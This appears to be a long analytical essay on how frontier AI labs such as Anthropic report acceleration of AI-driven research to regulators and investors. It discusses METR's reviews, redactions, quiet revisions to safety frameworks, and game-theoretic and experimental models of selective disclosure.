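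METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have described this result more informatively than "less than two". METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, although it thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

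A reader who made the sceptical inference would have come very close to METR's figure of 1.97. By the logic of Grossman's box of apples, a lab that writes "not yet by a factor of 2" is just short of 2. A reader who instead assumed the lab could be anywhere between 1.0 and 2.0 would have guessed the midpoint, 1.5.

The theory also fits less well because it assumes that the lab can prove what it publishes. If Anthropic could have proved "below 2.0", even the most suspicious regulator would have had to accept that it hadn't crossed the threshold. But Anthropic had only an uncertain estimate that fell below 2.0. Suppose two labs have estimates of 1.4 and 1.95, and each estimate has about a two-thirds chance of being within 0.25 of the truth. Both labs could sincerely write "not yet by a factor of 2", but with bell-shaped errors, the chance of really being past 2.0 is under 1% for the first lab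 and 42% for the second.

A regulator deciding whether to demand extra safeguards needs to know which of these labs it is dealing with, and the public sentence left out the private hedge that would have helped it tell. The difference matters more because an expected doubling is enough to cross Anthropic's threshold, and a lab just under 2 with a rising trend may already expect one.

News coverage added an ambiguity about the baseline. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes the report's comparison with "pre-AI-acceleration rates", the historical pace that Anthropic's policy uses. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) instead compares the pace of work with what it would be without AI. As in the earlier example of a lab running out of good ideas, the two comparisons can give very different speedup factors, so a regulator has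 to know the baseline to use the number.

### Why might the two versions differ?

Anthropic's public sentence did match its best guess. The company thought its central estimate, already below 2, was more likely too high than too low. It also publicly warned that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, because its models were becoming harder to measure with its best internal benchmarks. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, later similarly said of METR's findings that AI was speeding up research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

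Anthropic also gave the private version to METR. Although it could redact non-public information from METR's review, it let METR publish the finding about the threshold. A company determined to hide the difference between the versions could easily have done so. Hedges also get lost when someone shortens a long document for a wider audience, and even the public version was 186 pages long.

However, the missing hedge was the one that made the company look closer to its threshold. Anthropic has argued that publishing certain details would help its rivals, but it's hard to see how they could use an admission that a doubling was plausible, without those details. METR got 1.97 without hindsight, because the figures were already in the private report.

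None of this shows that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, but a regulator can correct for the wording without knowing the motive. When a lab reports that it hasn't crossed a threshold and gives no figure, the regulator can assume the lab is close to it and ask for the central estimate and the range.

The delay mattered too. The report came out on 14 August and described the company's position on 15 July, a gap that Mowshowitz thinks would have seemed fine a year earlier. METR's review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. A lab moving at twice the old pace makes about 32 weeks' worth of progress in that time. The day after the review appeared, Cotra, who hadn't seen the unredacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold. By then the company was telling investors that it might soon cross it.

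### True answers to narrower questions

METR agreed with Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that the risk from automated research was very low, but it based this on evidence from outside the report. That evidence included METR's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the report covered, and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

Besides the problems with the staff survey, METR objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for substantial acceleration before research was fully automated. Whether a model can replace researchers is a narrower question than whether it greatly speeds them up, and in early 2026 it was easier for a lab to answer reassuringly. A lab could have truthfully said that its model could not replace researchers, and a regulator would still have learned little about how much the model sped them up.

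METR also reviewed the changes Anthropic was expected to make to the public report. In its updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Someone who read only the conclusion couldn't have known how little the evidence supported it.

Later documents did address acceleration, though their wording changed over the summer. In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic stated that the model "does not cross our threshold for dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". But a lab's pace depends on all the models its staff use, including unreleased ones. A statement about one released model can be accurate while a stronger internal model takes the lab past the threshold.

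By September the company was describing its measurements, which showed no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in development, according to the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Read strictly, that could be true even of a lab that already expected a doubling, which is enough to cross the threshold. The card's wording could also mean that AI alone must account for a factor of 2, which is more than the policy requires.

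METR's later estimates show how much that last point could matter. If Anthropic is at 1.9 and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone accounts for a factor of 1.72. The total would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to account for a doubling. The summary's phrase could well be shorthand for the policy's full definition, but an outsider can't tell from the sentence alone.

According to the same summary, external testing produced consistent findings. METR (2026) did some of that testing, with ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 and five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. It asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. METR called the evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any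 specific threshold. The findings could therefore be consistent with Anthropic's claim even if the evaluation was a weak test of it.

Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication, though METR approved the final text. The card included both METR's caveats and Anthropic's more confident summary, but a regulator who read only the first few pages would have thought the outside support was stronger than it was.

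### What does "at least 1.5x" tell a regulator?

Mowshowitz reports that the Opus 5.5 card gives an acceleration factor of "at least 1.5x", which is an odd thing for a lab to publish if it only wants to look slow. A lower bound rules out the low values that such a lab would like the regulator to believe and leaves the high ones open. If every factor from 1.0 to 3.0 was equally likely beforehand, "at least 1.5" raises the regulator's estimate from 2.0 to 2.25. Silence would have raised it only to 2.17, assuming a 0.5 probability that the lab knew the factor.

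The effect is different if readers remember the number but forget the "at least" in front of it. Someone who reads "at least 1.5x" as 1.5x ends up 0.75 below the estimate the statement supports. A lab could honestly report a lower bound because that was all it could establish, and still benefit from this mistake.

The card also stated that internal measures didn't show a sustained doubling. If a regulator read the two statements together as a range from 1.5 to 2.0, its average estimate would be 1.75, and a fully sceptical reading would be 2.0. METR's figure of 1.9 in November was closer to the sceptical reading, though it drew on later data.

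The estimate also depends on which models it includes. According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised the Haiku card's 1.7x to about 1.9x. The missing scores were therefore worse news than the published ones, as they would be if a lab were selecting its indicators. The omission also has an ordinary explanation, because a system card covers a released model and labs usually don't discuss unreleased products. Whatever the reason, a regulator relying on the card would have placed the lab about 0.2 too low, a large error when the threshold is 2.0.

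### Changing the threshold

If a lab with an acceleration factor of 2.1 changes its policy to require that a doubling last a full year, it may be able to keep saying truthfully that it hasn't crossed its threshold, even though the factor hasn't changed. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic or any other frontier lab to change a threshold, or otherwise get around it, if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

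A regulator can allow for such a change only after noticing it. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected all the public versions that could be found of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks, and anything the developers had published about their changes. Zhu then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, who had to carry it out, how binding it was, what triggered it, what had to be disclosed or what followed from it.

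Under a strict standard, 64% of material changes were silent, meaning that the developer's own account didn't disclose both that the specific commitment had changed and in which direction. Under a lenient standard, which only requires the developer to mention the commitment or the group it belongs to, 30% were silent. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. By the strict standard, 70% of these were silent, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened one.

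Zhu considers two explanations for gaps in change logs. The people who write the logs may record only the changes they meant to make, in which case the gaps wouldn't favour the developer. Or organisations may make themselves look better than their conduct justifies, in which case they would leave out weakened commitments more often. The difference in the data points towards the second explanation. But there may also be a less deliberate reason, because people announcing a new document tend to describe what they added and can easily forget what they dropped.

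The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Claude models helped with the first round of coding, and Zhu then checked many of the rows, but no other person coded the changes independently. Repeated runs agreed well, but they could share the same mistakes. When a commitment became stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened, which pushes up the three-quarters figure. The study also covers commitments of every kind, so it doesn't show how often labs quietly loosen their rules on acceleration.

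Anthropic does fairly well in this comparison. It has published a marked-up copy of every revision of its scaling policy since version 2.2, so readers can find each change to the text, including the 2026 changes to the acceleration threshold. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The marked-up copy showed all five, but if Anthropic had published only its summaries, two would have been silent by the strict standard. At the other extreme, xAI did not describe the changes in any of its four revisions.

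Zhu argues that developers should have to list each change to their frameworks, because a justification can explain why a framework changed without showing what changed. California requires a justification for material modifications, but not a full list. Even a list is of limited use if nobody can compare it with the old text. For example, Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework with an itemised log of four versions, but it has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the log against them.

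## How do rivals and investors change the meaning of silence?

A lab may withhold its acceleration figures for reasons unrelated to regulators. Rivals may learn from them how to go faster, and investors may react with excitement or fear. Silence looks the same whatever the reason, so a regulator can't infer from it alone that the lab is hiding bad news.

### When publishing has a price

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that if disclosure harms a firm, that harm is enough to stop unraveling, even when everyone knows that the firm has information. The harm might come from competitors who use what they read. A manager with fairly bad news may then decide that correcting investors' low opinion isn't worth the harm, and stay silent along with managers whose news is terrible.

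Suppose that publishing harms a lab as much as a rise of 0.2 in the regulator's estimate, and that all factors from 1.0 to 3.0 are equally likely, as before. The regulator knows that every lab has a figure. If labs above a cutoff *c* stay silent, the regulator estimates their factor at (*c* + 3) / 2. For a lab at the cutoff, this is exactly as bad as publishing, which is equivalent to an estimate of *c* + 0.2, so *c* is 2.6. Labs above 2.6 therefore stay silent, and the regulator estimates their factor at 2.8. A lab at 2.7 could lower its estimate by 0.1 by publishing, but the harm from publishing would be equivalent to a rise of 0.2.

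| Cost of publishing | Labs that stay silent | Estimate of a silent lab | Chance that a silent lab is past 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 2.8 (10%) | 2.9 | 100% |
| 0.2 | above 2.6 (20%) | 2.8 | 100% |
| 0.5 | above 2.0 (50%) | 2.5 | 100% |
| 0.8 | above 1.4 (80%) | 2.2 | 63% |
| 1.0 | all | 2.0 | 50% |

When the cost of publishing is 0.5 or less, every silent lab has more than doubled its research speed, so a regulator with a threshold of 2.0 could act on silence alone. At higher costs, slower labs also stay silent, and at 1.0 no lab publishes.

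Doubt about whether labs have figures would make the same 20% of informed labs withhold if the probability that a lab was informed were about 0.94. The regulator would then estimate a silent lab at 2.6 instead of 2.8, because a quarter of the silent labs would have nothing to publish. The chance that a silent lab was past 2.0 would be 88%. Even a 1% chance that a lab has no figures is enough to silence 9% of informed labs, whereas a disclosure cost of 0.01 silences only 1%.

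Real labs may have both excuses. With an informed probability of 0.9 and a cost of 0.2, informed labs above 2.29 withhold. That is 35% of them, compared with 24% for the doubt alone and 20% for the cost alone. The regulator's estimate of a silent lab is 2.49, slightly lower than the 2.52 it would be without the cost, because the cost has brought milder figures into the silent group. (Combining two models like this takes some liberty. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, called the field an "eclectic commingling" of stylised models, each covering a small piece of the subject, and found no theory that unified them.)

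### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic opens with a notice about redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR described the important gaps as well as it could, though some were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

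The redactions affected the numbers as well as the supporting detail. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reported that the redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of acceleration.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions. According to Brinsa, he conceded that outsiders would find it harder to check METR's work, but thought publication would expose valuable secrets and help rivals speed up. METR recorded the company's reasoning without endorsing it, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

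A regulator shouldn't treat these redactions like ordinary silence. METR had read the evidence that Anthropic removed, so its estimate of roughly 2 already takes that evidence into account. Assuming the worst about the missing passages would mean supposing that METR had seen alarming evidence and ignored it. But the regulator can't check whether METR weighed the evidence well.

However, METR can't assess evidence it never saw. Brinsa reports that METR's access exceeded its expectations, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. Unlike a redaction, which removes material an outsider has read, a declined request can keep evidence from METR entirely.

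### Trade secrets or bad news?

Anthropic might have been protecting its methods from rivals, itself from regulators, or both. The difference matters because a silent lab with no secrets can be mistaken for one that has them.

Suppose every lab has a figure for its acceleration factor, but publishing would expose trade secrets at half of them, which would hurt those labs as much as a 0.8 rise in the regulator's estimate. The regulator can't tell which labs have secrets. In equilibrium it estimates a silent lab's factor at 2.43. Labs with secrets stay silent if their factor is above 1.63, and labs without secrets do so if theirs is above 2.43. About 29% of the silent labs have no commercial reason for silence. If the regulator could identify them, they would all have to publish, because unraveling would work on them as usual. Any lab can call its data commercially sensitive, so the claim doesn't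 help the regulator tell the two groups apart unless someone can check it.

Anthropic left METR's conclusions in the report, which is some evidence that rivals were its main concern. A lab that mostly wanted to hide its speed would have gained more by removing them. METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled and that the company's August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as Chan and Huamani quote it. This evidence is limited, because blacking out the conclusions would have alarmed regulators even more. Anthropic also couldn't have removed anything important without readers learning of it, since METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions in its companion review of the August report, which it did under the same terms.

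The two motives are also hard to separate because both often give a lab reason to withhold the same facts. A record of which research tasks AI now does well, and how much time that saves, would show rivals where to direct their effort and show a regulator how fast the lab is moving. The details are probably worth more to rivals when the lab's methods work better, so even a lab with purely commercial motives would redact more if it was moving fast. A regulator can therefore treat heavy redaction as mild evidence of a high factor without determining the lab's motive.

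If Anthropic's stated reason is true and the missing details would accelerate other developers, publishing them would also worsen the problem the regulator is trying to manage. A lab that sincerely wanted the industry to slow down would keep such details from its rivals. But this is a much weaker reason not to show them to an official in private.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November asking for METR's unredacted report and the basis for the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), saying that Anthropic could not give the committee the missing information because it was "highly commercially sensitive". White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to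 verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was continuing to assess.

The same day, in a letter of the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity was a reason to keep the material from the public, but that this did not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. Byrne also saw the company's reasoning as a sign that frontier labs put competition with their peers ahead of public safety.

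This request is a better test of Anthropic's motives than the redactions are, because a confidential copy need not reach any rival. If Anthropic agreed, the commercial explanation would look much stronger. A second refusal would count against that explanation, but not decisively, because a committee can leak and other parliaments could be expected to ask for the same access. Anthropic trusted METR with the evidence, but METR let the company remove non-public information before publication, and a parliamentary committee may not accept those terms.

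### A warning that speeds up a competitor

Verrecchia's model takes the cost of disclosure as given. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) shows how a rival's reaction could create that cost, using a model of a lab that discovers something dangerous.

Lab A runs a safety evaluation, which may produce verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, such as the ability to find serious flaws in widely used software. If it does, the lab can publish a warning or stay silent. Otherwise, it can only stay silent. A warning helps defenders protect themselves, for example by repairing the software. It also reaches lab B, a rival that can keep to its research plan or speed up.

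The warning proves that the danger is real and gives no direct information about lab A's progress. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so lab B can draw its own conclusions. Ding makes four further assumptions about the two labs:

- Lab B gains more from speeding up if lab A is advanced, because it still has a chance to catch up.
- A confirmed danger makes it riskier for lab B to rush.
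- Without any news, lab B would keep to its plan.
- Lab A loses more from being chased if it is advanced, because it has a more valuable lead to protect.

In Ding's numerical example, 20% of evaluations find a danger, and 70% of the labs that find one are advanced, compared with 10% of the rest. Lab B speeds up only if it thinks lab A is at least 60% likely to be advanced. If lab B speeds up, lab A loses 3 if it is advanced and 1 if it is not. A warning is worth 4 to lab A, but preparing it reduces lab A's payoff by anything from 0 to 12, and only lab A knows the amount.

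If lab B never reacted, a third of each kind of lab would warn. Advanced labs would then send 70% of the warnings, so lab B would want to speed up. But if lab B always reacted, an advanced lab would warn only when its preparation cost was below 1, while other labs would warn at any cost below 3. Advanced labs would then send only 44% of the warnings, so lab B would have no reason to speed up.

In equilibrium, lab B speeds up after 61% of warnings. This leads 18% of advanced labs with evidence of danger to warn, and 28% of other labs with such evidence. Exactly 60% of warnings then come from advanced labs, so lab B is indifferent between speeding up and not. With the same evidence of danger, a lab with a preparation cost of 3 warns if it isn't advanced and stays silent if it is.

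So advanced labs are more likely to withhold, even with no regulator to fear. Yet silence reveals very little in this example, and whether it is bad news depends on whether the outsider knows that the lab has found a danger. If the outsider knows this, silence raises the chance that the lab is advanced from 70% to 73%. If not, silence lowers the chance from 22% to 20%, because most silent labs have found nothing and few of those are advanced.

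### Why paying for warnings can backfire

A government that wants more warnings could reward labs for publishing them. Suppose a subsidy raises the value of a warning in Ding's example from 4 to 5. If lab B's behaviour stayed the same, 46% more advanced labs would warn but only 29% more of the others. A warning would then be a stronger sign of progress, so lab B would want to speed up after every warning, and many advanced labs would go back to staying silent. The example reaches equilibrium again when lab B speeds up after 76% of warnings instead of 61%. More labs of both kinds would then warn than before the subsidy, but 60% of warnings would still come from advanced labs.

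An official who checked only the published warnings would see more of them, all valid, from the same mix of labs, but would miss that each warning was now more likely to make a rival speed up.

The effect on safety depends on the size of the subsidy. In the example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by three percentage points and a rival that speeds up adds four, so warnings increase the risk overall if they provoke a rival more than 75% of the time. Without a subsidy, the lab gains from a warning only by reducing an accident risk that it shares, so it will pay to prepare one and accept a rival's pursuit only if the warning makes an accident less likely overall. Unsubsidized warnings therefore reduce risk in the model, but a large enough subsidy can persuade labs to publish warnings that increase it.

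A small subsidy still helps in the example, because a lab ignores the harm that an accident would do to others and so warns too rarely. The best subsidy is 1.725, which brings the total value of a warning to about 2.5. Above a total of 4.95 warnings do more harm than good. (Ding also finds that a confidential channel alongside public warnings can greatly reduce the pursuit.)

Ding opens with Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model while helping defenders repair the vulnerabilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "fear-based marketing". OpenAI later expanded its own programme of trusted access for cybersecurity, but Ding concedes that it's impossible to tell from the public record whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.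 Better evidence that labs react to news of each other's progress comes from OpenAI, which reports that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

The model has one rival, one decision and invented numbers. The direction of its result also depends on lab B still being able to catch up. If lab A's lead were too large to close, news of its progress would discourage lab B, and advanced labs would have more reason to disclose their progress. The mix of labs stays exactly the same only if every rival has the same tipping point. If rivals differ, a subsidy makes the mix somewhat more advanced, though by less than it would if rivals didn't react.

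Ding's warnings about software flaws reveal a lab's progress only indirectly, whereas an acceleration figure measures it directly. If each warning in the example also revealed whether the lab was advanced, Lab B would speed up after every warning from an advanced lab and ignore the others. Among labs with evidence, the share that publish would fall from 18% to 8% for advanced labs and rise from 28% to 33% for other labs. If acceleration figures work the same way, fast labs have an even stronger commercial reason to keep quiet than the model suggests.

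### Readers who want opposite things

A rival's reaction gives a fast lab a reason to stay silent, but investors may give it a reason to speak. A company files an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the American public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. An investor who believes in that plan should welcome a high acceleration factor. If investors were the only audience, the fastest labs would publish first and silence would suggest that a lab was slow.

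When a firm's disclosures reach both investors and a rival, silence can mean either good or bad news. Ding describes a 1990 model of this situation by Alfred Wagenhofer, in which the rival may respond to a disclosure with a step that harms the firm. Firms with quite different news can therefore all stay silent. A regulator that acts once a firm crosses a threshold can have the same effect as the rival.

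Suppose a lab wants investors to think its factor is as high as possible, but loses the equivalent of 0.8 points if the regulator's estimate passes 2.0 and it intervenes. Both audiences see the same disclosures. In one equilibrium they estimate a silent lab at 1.76, so the regulator leaves it alone:

| True factor | What the lab does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.76 | Stays silent | Investors think better of it than they would if they knew |
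| 1.76 to 2.0 | Publishes | It impresses investors without triggering intervention |
| 2.0 to 2.56 | Stays silent | Intervention would cost more than investors' approval is worth |
| 2.56 to 3.0 | Publishes | Investors' approval outweighs the intervention |

About 42% of the silent labs are past the threshold, and the rest are too slow to impress investors. The fastest labs publish, the reverse of what happens when labs care only about the regulator. Other equilibria exist, including one in which every lab publishes because investors would assume a silent lab was the slowest. Still, the example offers another possible explanation for a lab that publishes 1.9, since a lab just below the threshold can please investors without consequences from the regulator.

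In that example the lab knows exactly how each audience will respond. Bond and Zeng, in *Silence is Safest*, consider a firm that doesn't know what its audience wants, such as one unsure whether an investor or a regulator will receive its disclosure. For this uncertainty to stop unraveling, the firm must also dislike risk. Otherwise, the firms that expect to gain most from disclosure would still go first.

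Suppose a lab can't predict whether investors' enthusiasm or regulators' alarm will affect it more. At a factor of 1.8, the two effects would cancel out. A lab that publishes 3.0 gains 1.2 if investors matter more and loses 1.2 if regulators do. A lab that publishes 1.0 loses 0.8 in the first case and gains 0.8 in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, every lab's average gain is zero, so a cautious lab considers only how much its result could vary.

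In one equilibrium, both audiences estimate a silent lab's factor at 2.08, which leaves the lab with a gamble of only 0.28. Labs with factors below 1.52 or above 2.08 therefore stay silent, and those in between publish. Bond and Zeng find more generally that firms with extreme information withhold it, firms with moderate information disclose it, and more cautious firms withhold more. The estimate of 2.08 is right on average, even though no silent lab has a factor between 1.52 and 2.08.

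The two approaches give different predictions for the fastest labs, which are the ones a regulator would most like to identify. These labs publish if they are confident that investors' rewards will exceed the cost of regulation, and stay silent if they see publishing as a gamble. In both cases, a regulator that assumed silent labs were among the fastest would be badly wrong about the slow labs, which stay silent because they have nothing that would impress investors.

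Investors may not want a high factor, either. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a story from the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that some observers worry faster research will also push down the cost and price of running models, so labs may not keep the value they create. New safety constraints could also delay products.

### From "may imminently meet" to met

Anthropic amended its S-1 on 2 November 2026 and, according to 杨, added material on how AI was accelerating its research and on the risks of this. The company warned that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold in its safety policy, based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. It had not yet judged any current model to be past the threshold and was still assessing the data. METR published its assessment three days after the amendment.

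*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the two documents that followed. In a system card dated 9 November for the new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a second amendment to the S-1, the company announced that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

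Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company expects its research to go. Under Anthropic's policy, an expected doubling is enough.

Investors received a stronger statement in the filing than readers of the system card did. Both documents were public, and regulators could read the filing as easily as investors could, so the difference is only weak evidence that the company was trying to please both audiences. 杨 notes that the passage in the first amendment also gave the company grounds to stress its technical strength while warning investors of new constraints. METR had already made a rough doubling public by the time of the second amendment, so the determination revealed less than it would have a month earlier.

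### What did securities law require?

If the law forced Anthropic to tell investors about the threshold, the filings are weak evidence of what the company would volunteer. US law makes a company liable if its registration statement omits a material fact that was required or that was needed to keep its other statements from misleading readers. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to extra security work and could delay its models, so its lawyers could easily have considered it material.

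Anthropic is more likely to have been compelled to make the second amendment than the first. Once it had determined that it had met the threshold, the earlier wording described something that had already happened as a possibility. US courts have allowed investors to sue companies over such warnings, so leaving the text unchanged would have been legally risky. In the first amendment, the company was reporting an expectation and had more freedom to decide how much to disclose. An outsider can't tell from the wording whether the company chose to add the passage or whether its lawyers or the Commission's staff pressed for it.

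Even the second amendment depended on a decision that securities law left to Anthropic, which wrote the threshold, judged whether it had met it, and chose when to judge. The law can make a determination public, but a company that feared the disclosure could delay the determination. The sentence that Zinner quotes also gives no acceleration factor, so a regulator learned that Anthropic expected at least a doubling, but not how much more.

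Fear of lawsuits can also make a filing too alarming. A company that warns of a risk too early usually has less to fear from investors than one that warns too late, so a prospectus tends to include every risk the company's lawyers can think of. A regulator should therefore give a little less weight to "may imminently meet" in a prospectus than to the same words in a risk report. Leaving the subject out of a prospectus altogether would be more telling than leaving it out of a blog post, because the company would be risking a lawsuit.

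This pressure applies mainly to labs that sell shares to the public. A lab that raises money privately is still barred from defrauding its investors, but it doesn't have to file a public prospectus. If a lab belongs to a company as large as Alphabet, Google's parent, an internal research threshold may not matter enough to shareholders for the law to require the company to disclose it.

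## Do real audiences treat silence as bad news?

In most of the examples so far, the regulator correctly works out what silence means. In experiments, real people treat silence as bad news but tend to underestimate how bad it is, and informed parties notice this and withhold more. Evidence from food, films and restaurants is broadly consistent with this, except that some of the best firms also stay silent.

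### A secret number and a guess

In the simplest test, one person (the sender) has private information and can reveal it or stay silent, and another (the receiver) has to guess it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders in such a game revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback. When asked, senders predicted receivers' guesses accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions. Senders therefore seem to have withheld information because they expected receivers to guess too favourably.

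In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) ran a similar game with 78 people in Munich. The sender's number was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 5. Senders earned more when receivers guessed high, and receivers earned more when they guessed accurately. Everyone played 15 rounds with randomly chosen partners and learned the true number after each round.

Senders almost never revealed a 0 or a 1. They revealed a 2 about 40% of the time, and higher numbers more than 80% of the time. If receivers were fully sceptical, any sender with a number above 0 would reveal it. When senders stayed silent, their average number was 1.25, but receivers guessed 1.65 on average. A receiver who ignored the silence would have guessed 2.5, so receivers made about 68% of the correct adjustment.

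That average combines two groups of receivers of broadly similar size. After silence, the sophisticated group's guesses clustered around 1, which is close to the truth, while the naive group's clustered at exactly 2.5, as if silence carried no information.

Another 80 people played a version in which the sender could also give a range that included the true number. Most senders chose a range from their own number up to 5, such as "2 to 5" for a 2. By the logic of Grossman's box of apples, the receiver should guess the bottom of the range. After a vague message or silence, the true number was on average 13% of the way up the range, while receivers guessed 25%. A naive receiver would guess the midpoint, 50%, so these receivers also made about 68% of the correct adjustment. No receiver in either version had trouble interpreting an exact number.

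Senders who followed the most profitable strategy benefited from being able to give ranges. The average guess was 3.40 when they could and 2.87 when they had to choose between an exact number and silence. Companies with experienced communications staff probably resemble these senders more than they resemble the average participant.

Audiences also find it harder to interpret messages when different types of sender want to pass for each other. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet (2015), in *An experimental investigation of communication with evidence*, compared games that differed in which senders wanted to pass for which others. In some games these wishes formed a circle, as they would if fast labs wanted to look slow to regulators and slow labs wanted to look fast to investors. Receivers did better in the games without a circle, where they tended to be sceptical of vague messages and became more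 so over time. A later version, Hagenbach and Perez's *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, reports that senders whose interests matched the receiver's disclosed everything, while the others were vague.

### What incomplete scepticism costs the regulator

A regulator that reacts to silence as the Munich receivers did would give fast labs a good deal of cover, even under conditions where unraveling should work perfectly. Suppose every lab has a figure, publishing is free and all factors from 1.0 to 3.0 are equally likely. The regulator starts at 2.0 and makes only a fraction *k* of the correct adjustment when a lab is silent. If labs above a cutoff *c* stay silent, their true average is (*c* + 3) / 2, so the regulator's estimate is

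estimate = 2 + *k*((*c* + 3) / 2 − 2)

Setting this equal to *c*, as before, gives *c* = (4 − *k*) / (2 − *k*).

| Share of the correct adjustment | Cutoff (and estimate of a silent lab) | Labs that stay silent | True average of silent labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.00 | none | (3.00) |
| 90% | 2.82 | 9% | 2.91 |
| 68% | 2.52 | 24% | 2.76 |
| 50% | 2.33 | 33% | 2.67 |
| 0% | 2.00 | 50% | 2.50 |

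Some of these cutoffs match those in the earlier table, where the regulator reasoned perfectly but doubted whether labs had figures, because a shortfall in scepticism gives the same cutoff as a doubt equal to its square. A 10% shortfall hides as many figures as a 1% doubt, and a 32% shortfall hides about as many as a 10% doubt. But the regulator that doubts is right about silent labs on average, whereas the one with the Munich shortfall puts them 0.24 too low.

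Both problems can occur together. If the regulator thinks 90% of labs have a figure and makes only 68% of the adjustment, a third of informed labs withhold. The regulator then estimates a silent lab's figure at 2.34, when the true average for silent labs is 2.50.

A single regulator might be completely naive or completely sophisticated, unlike the average of a crowd. But a lab that can't tell which kind it faces, and cares about the estimate it can expect on average, will choose roughly the same cutoff as it would for a crowd.

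### When senders choose the best evidence

Audiences find selected evidence at least as hard to interpret as silence. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 414 students at Columbia and New York University.

The sender knew whether an urn was red or yellow and saw some balls drawn from it, each marked A, B, C or D. In a red urn 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds, and in a yellow urn these shares were reversed. The sender could show the receiver up to one ball in some sessions and up to three in others. The number of balls drawn was either equal to this limit, 10 or 50, and the receiver knew which. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red, and the sender wanted that estimate to be high.

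When senders had no spare balls, they showed only about two-thirds of those they could have shown. With 10 or 50 to choose from, they showed nearly the maximum and picked the best ones. The table gives the average amount, in percentage points, by which receivers overestimated the chance of a red urn:

| What the receiver saw | One-ball limit | Three-ball limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every ball the sender had | 5.0 | −3.3 |
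| No balls, from a sender with no spares | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| The full number, chosen from 10 | 11.6 | 4.7 |
| The full number, chosen from 50 | 10.1 | 11.3 |

Receivers partly allowed for selection. When the sender had only one ball and showed an A, receivers put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average, which is correct. When the sender had 50 balls, receivers lowered this to 64%. But someone who draws 50 balls from a yellow urn will find at least one A more than 99% of the time. If every sender had shown the best ball available, an A would have been almost no evidence of a red urn, and the correct estimate would have been close to 50%.

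Some senders refused to play this way, so an A was worth a little more than that. In three of the six versions, between 9% and 18% of senders showed good balls when the urn was red, but when it was yellow they avoided misleading ones and often showed the worst they had. Farina and colleagues call them deception-averse. With three balls to show from 50, they earned 51 points a round on average, compared with 65 for senders who always picked the best. A few labs might also publish unflattering figures to their own disadvantage, and a regulator that assumed every lab was trying to look slow would misjudge them.

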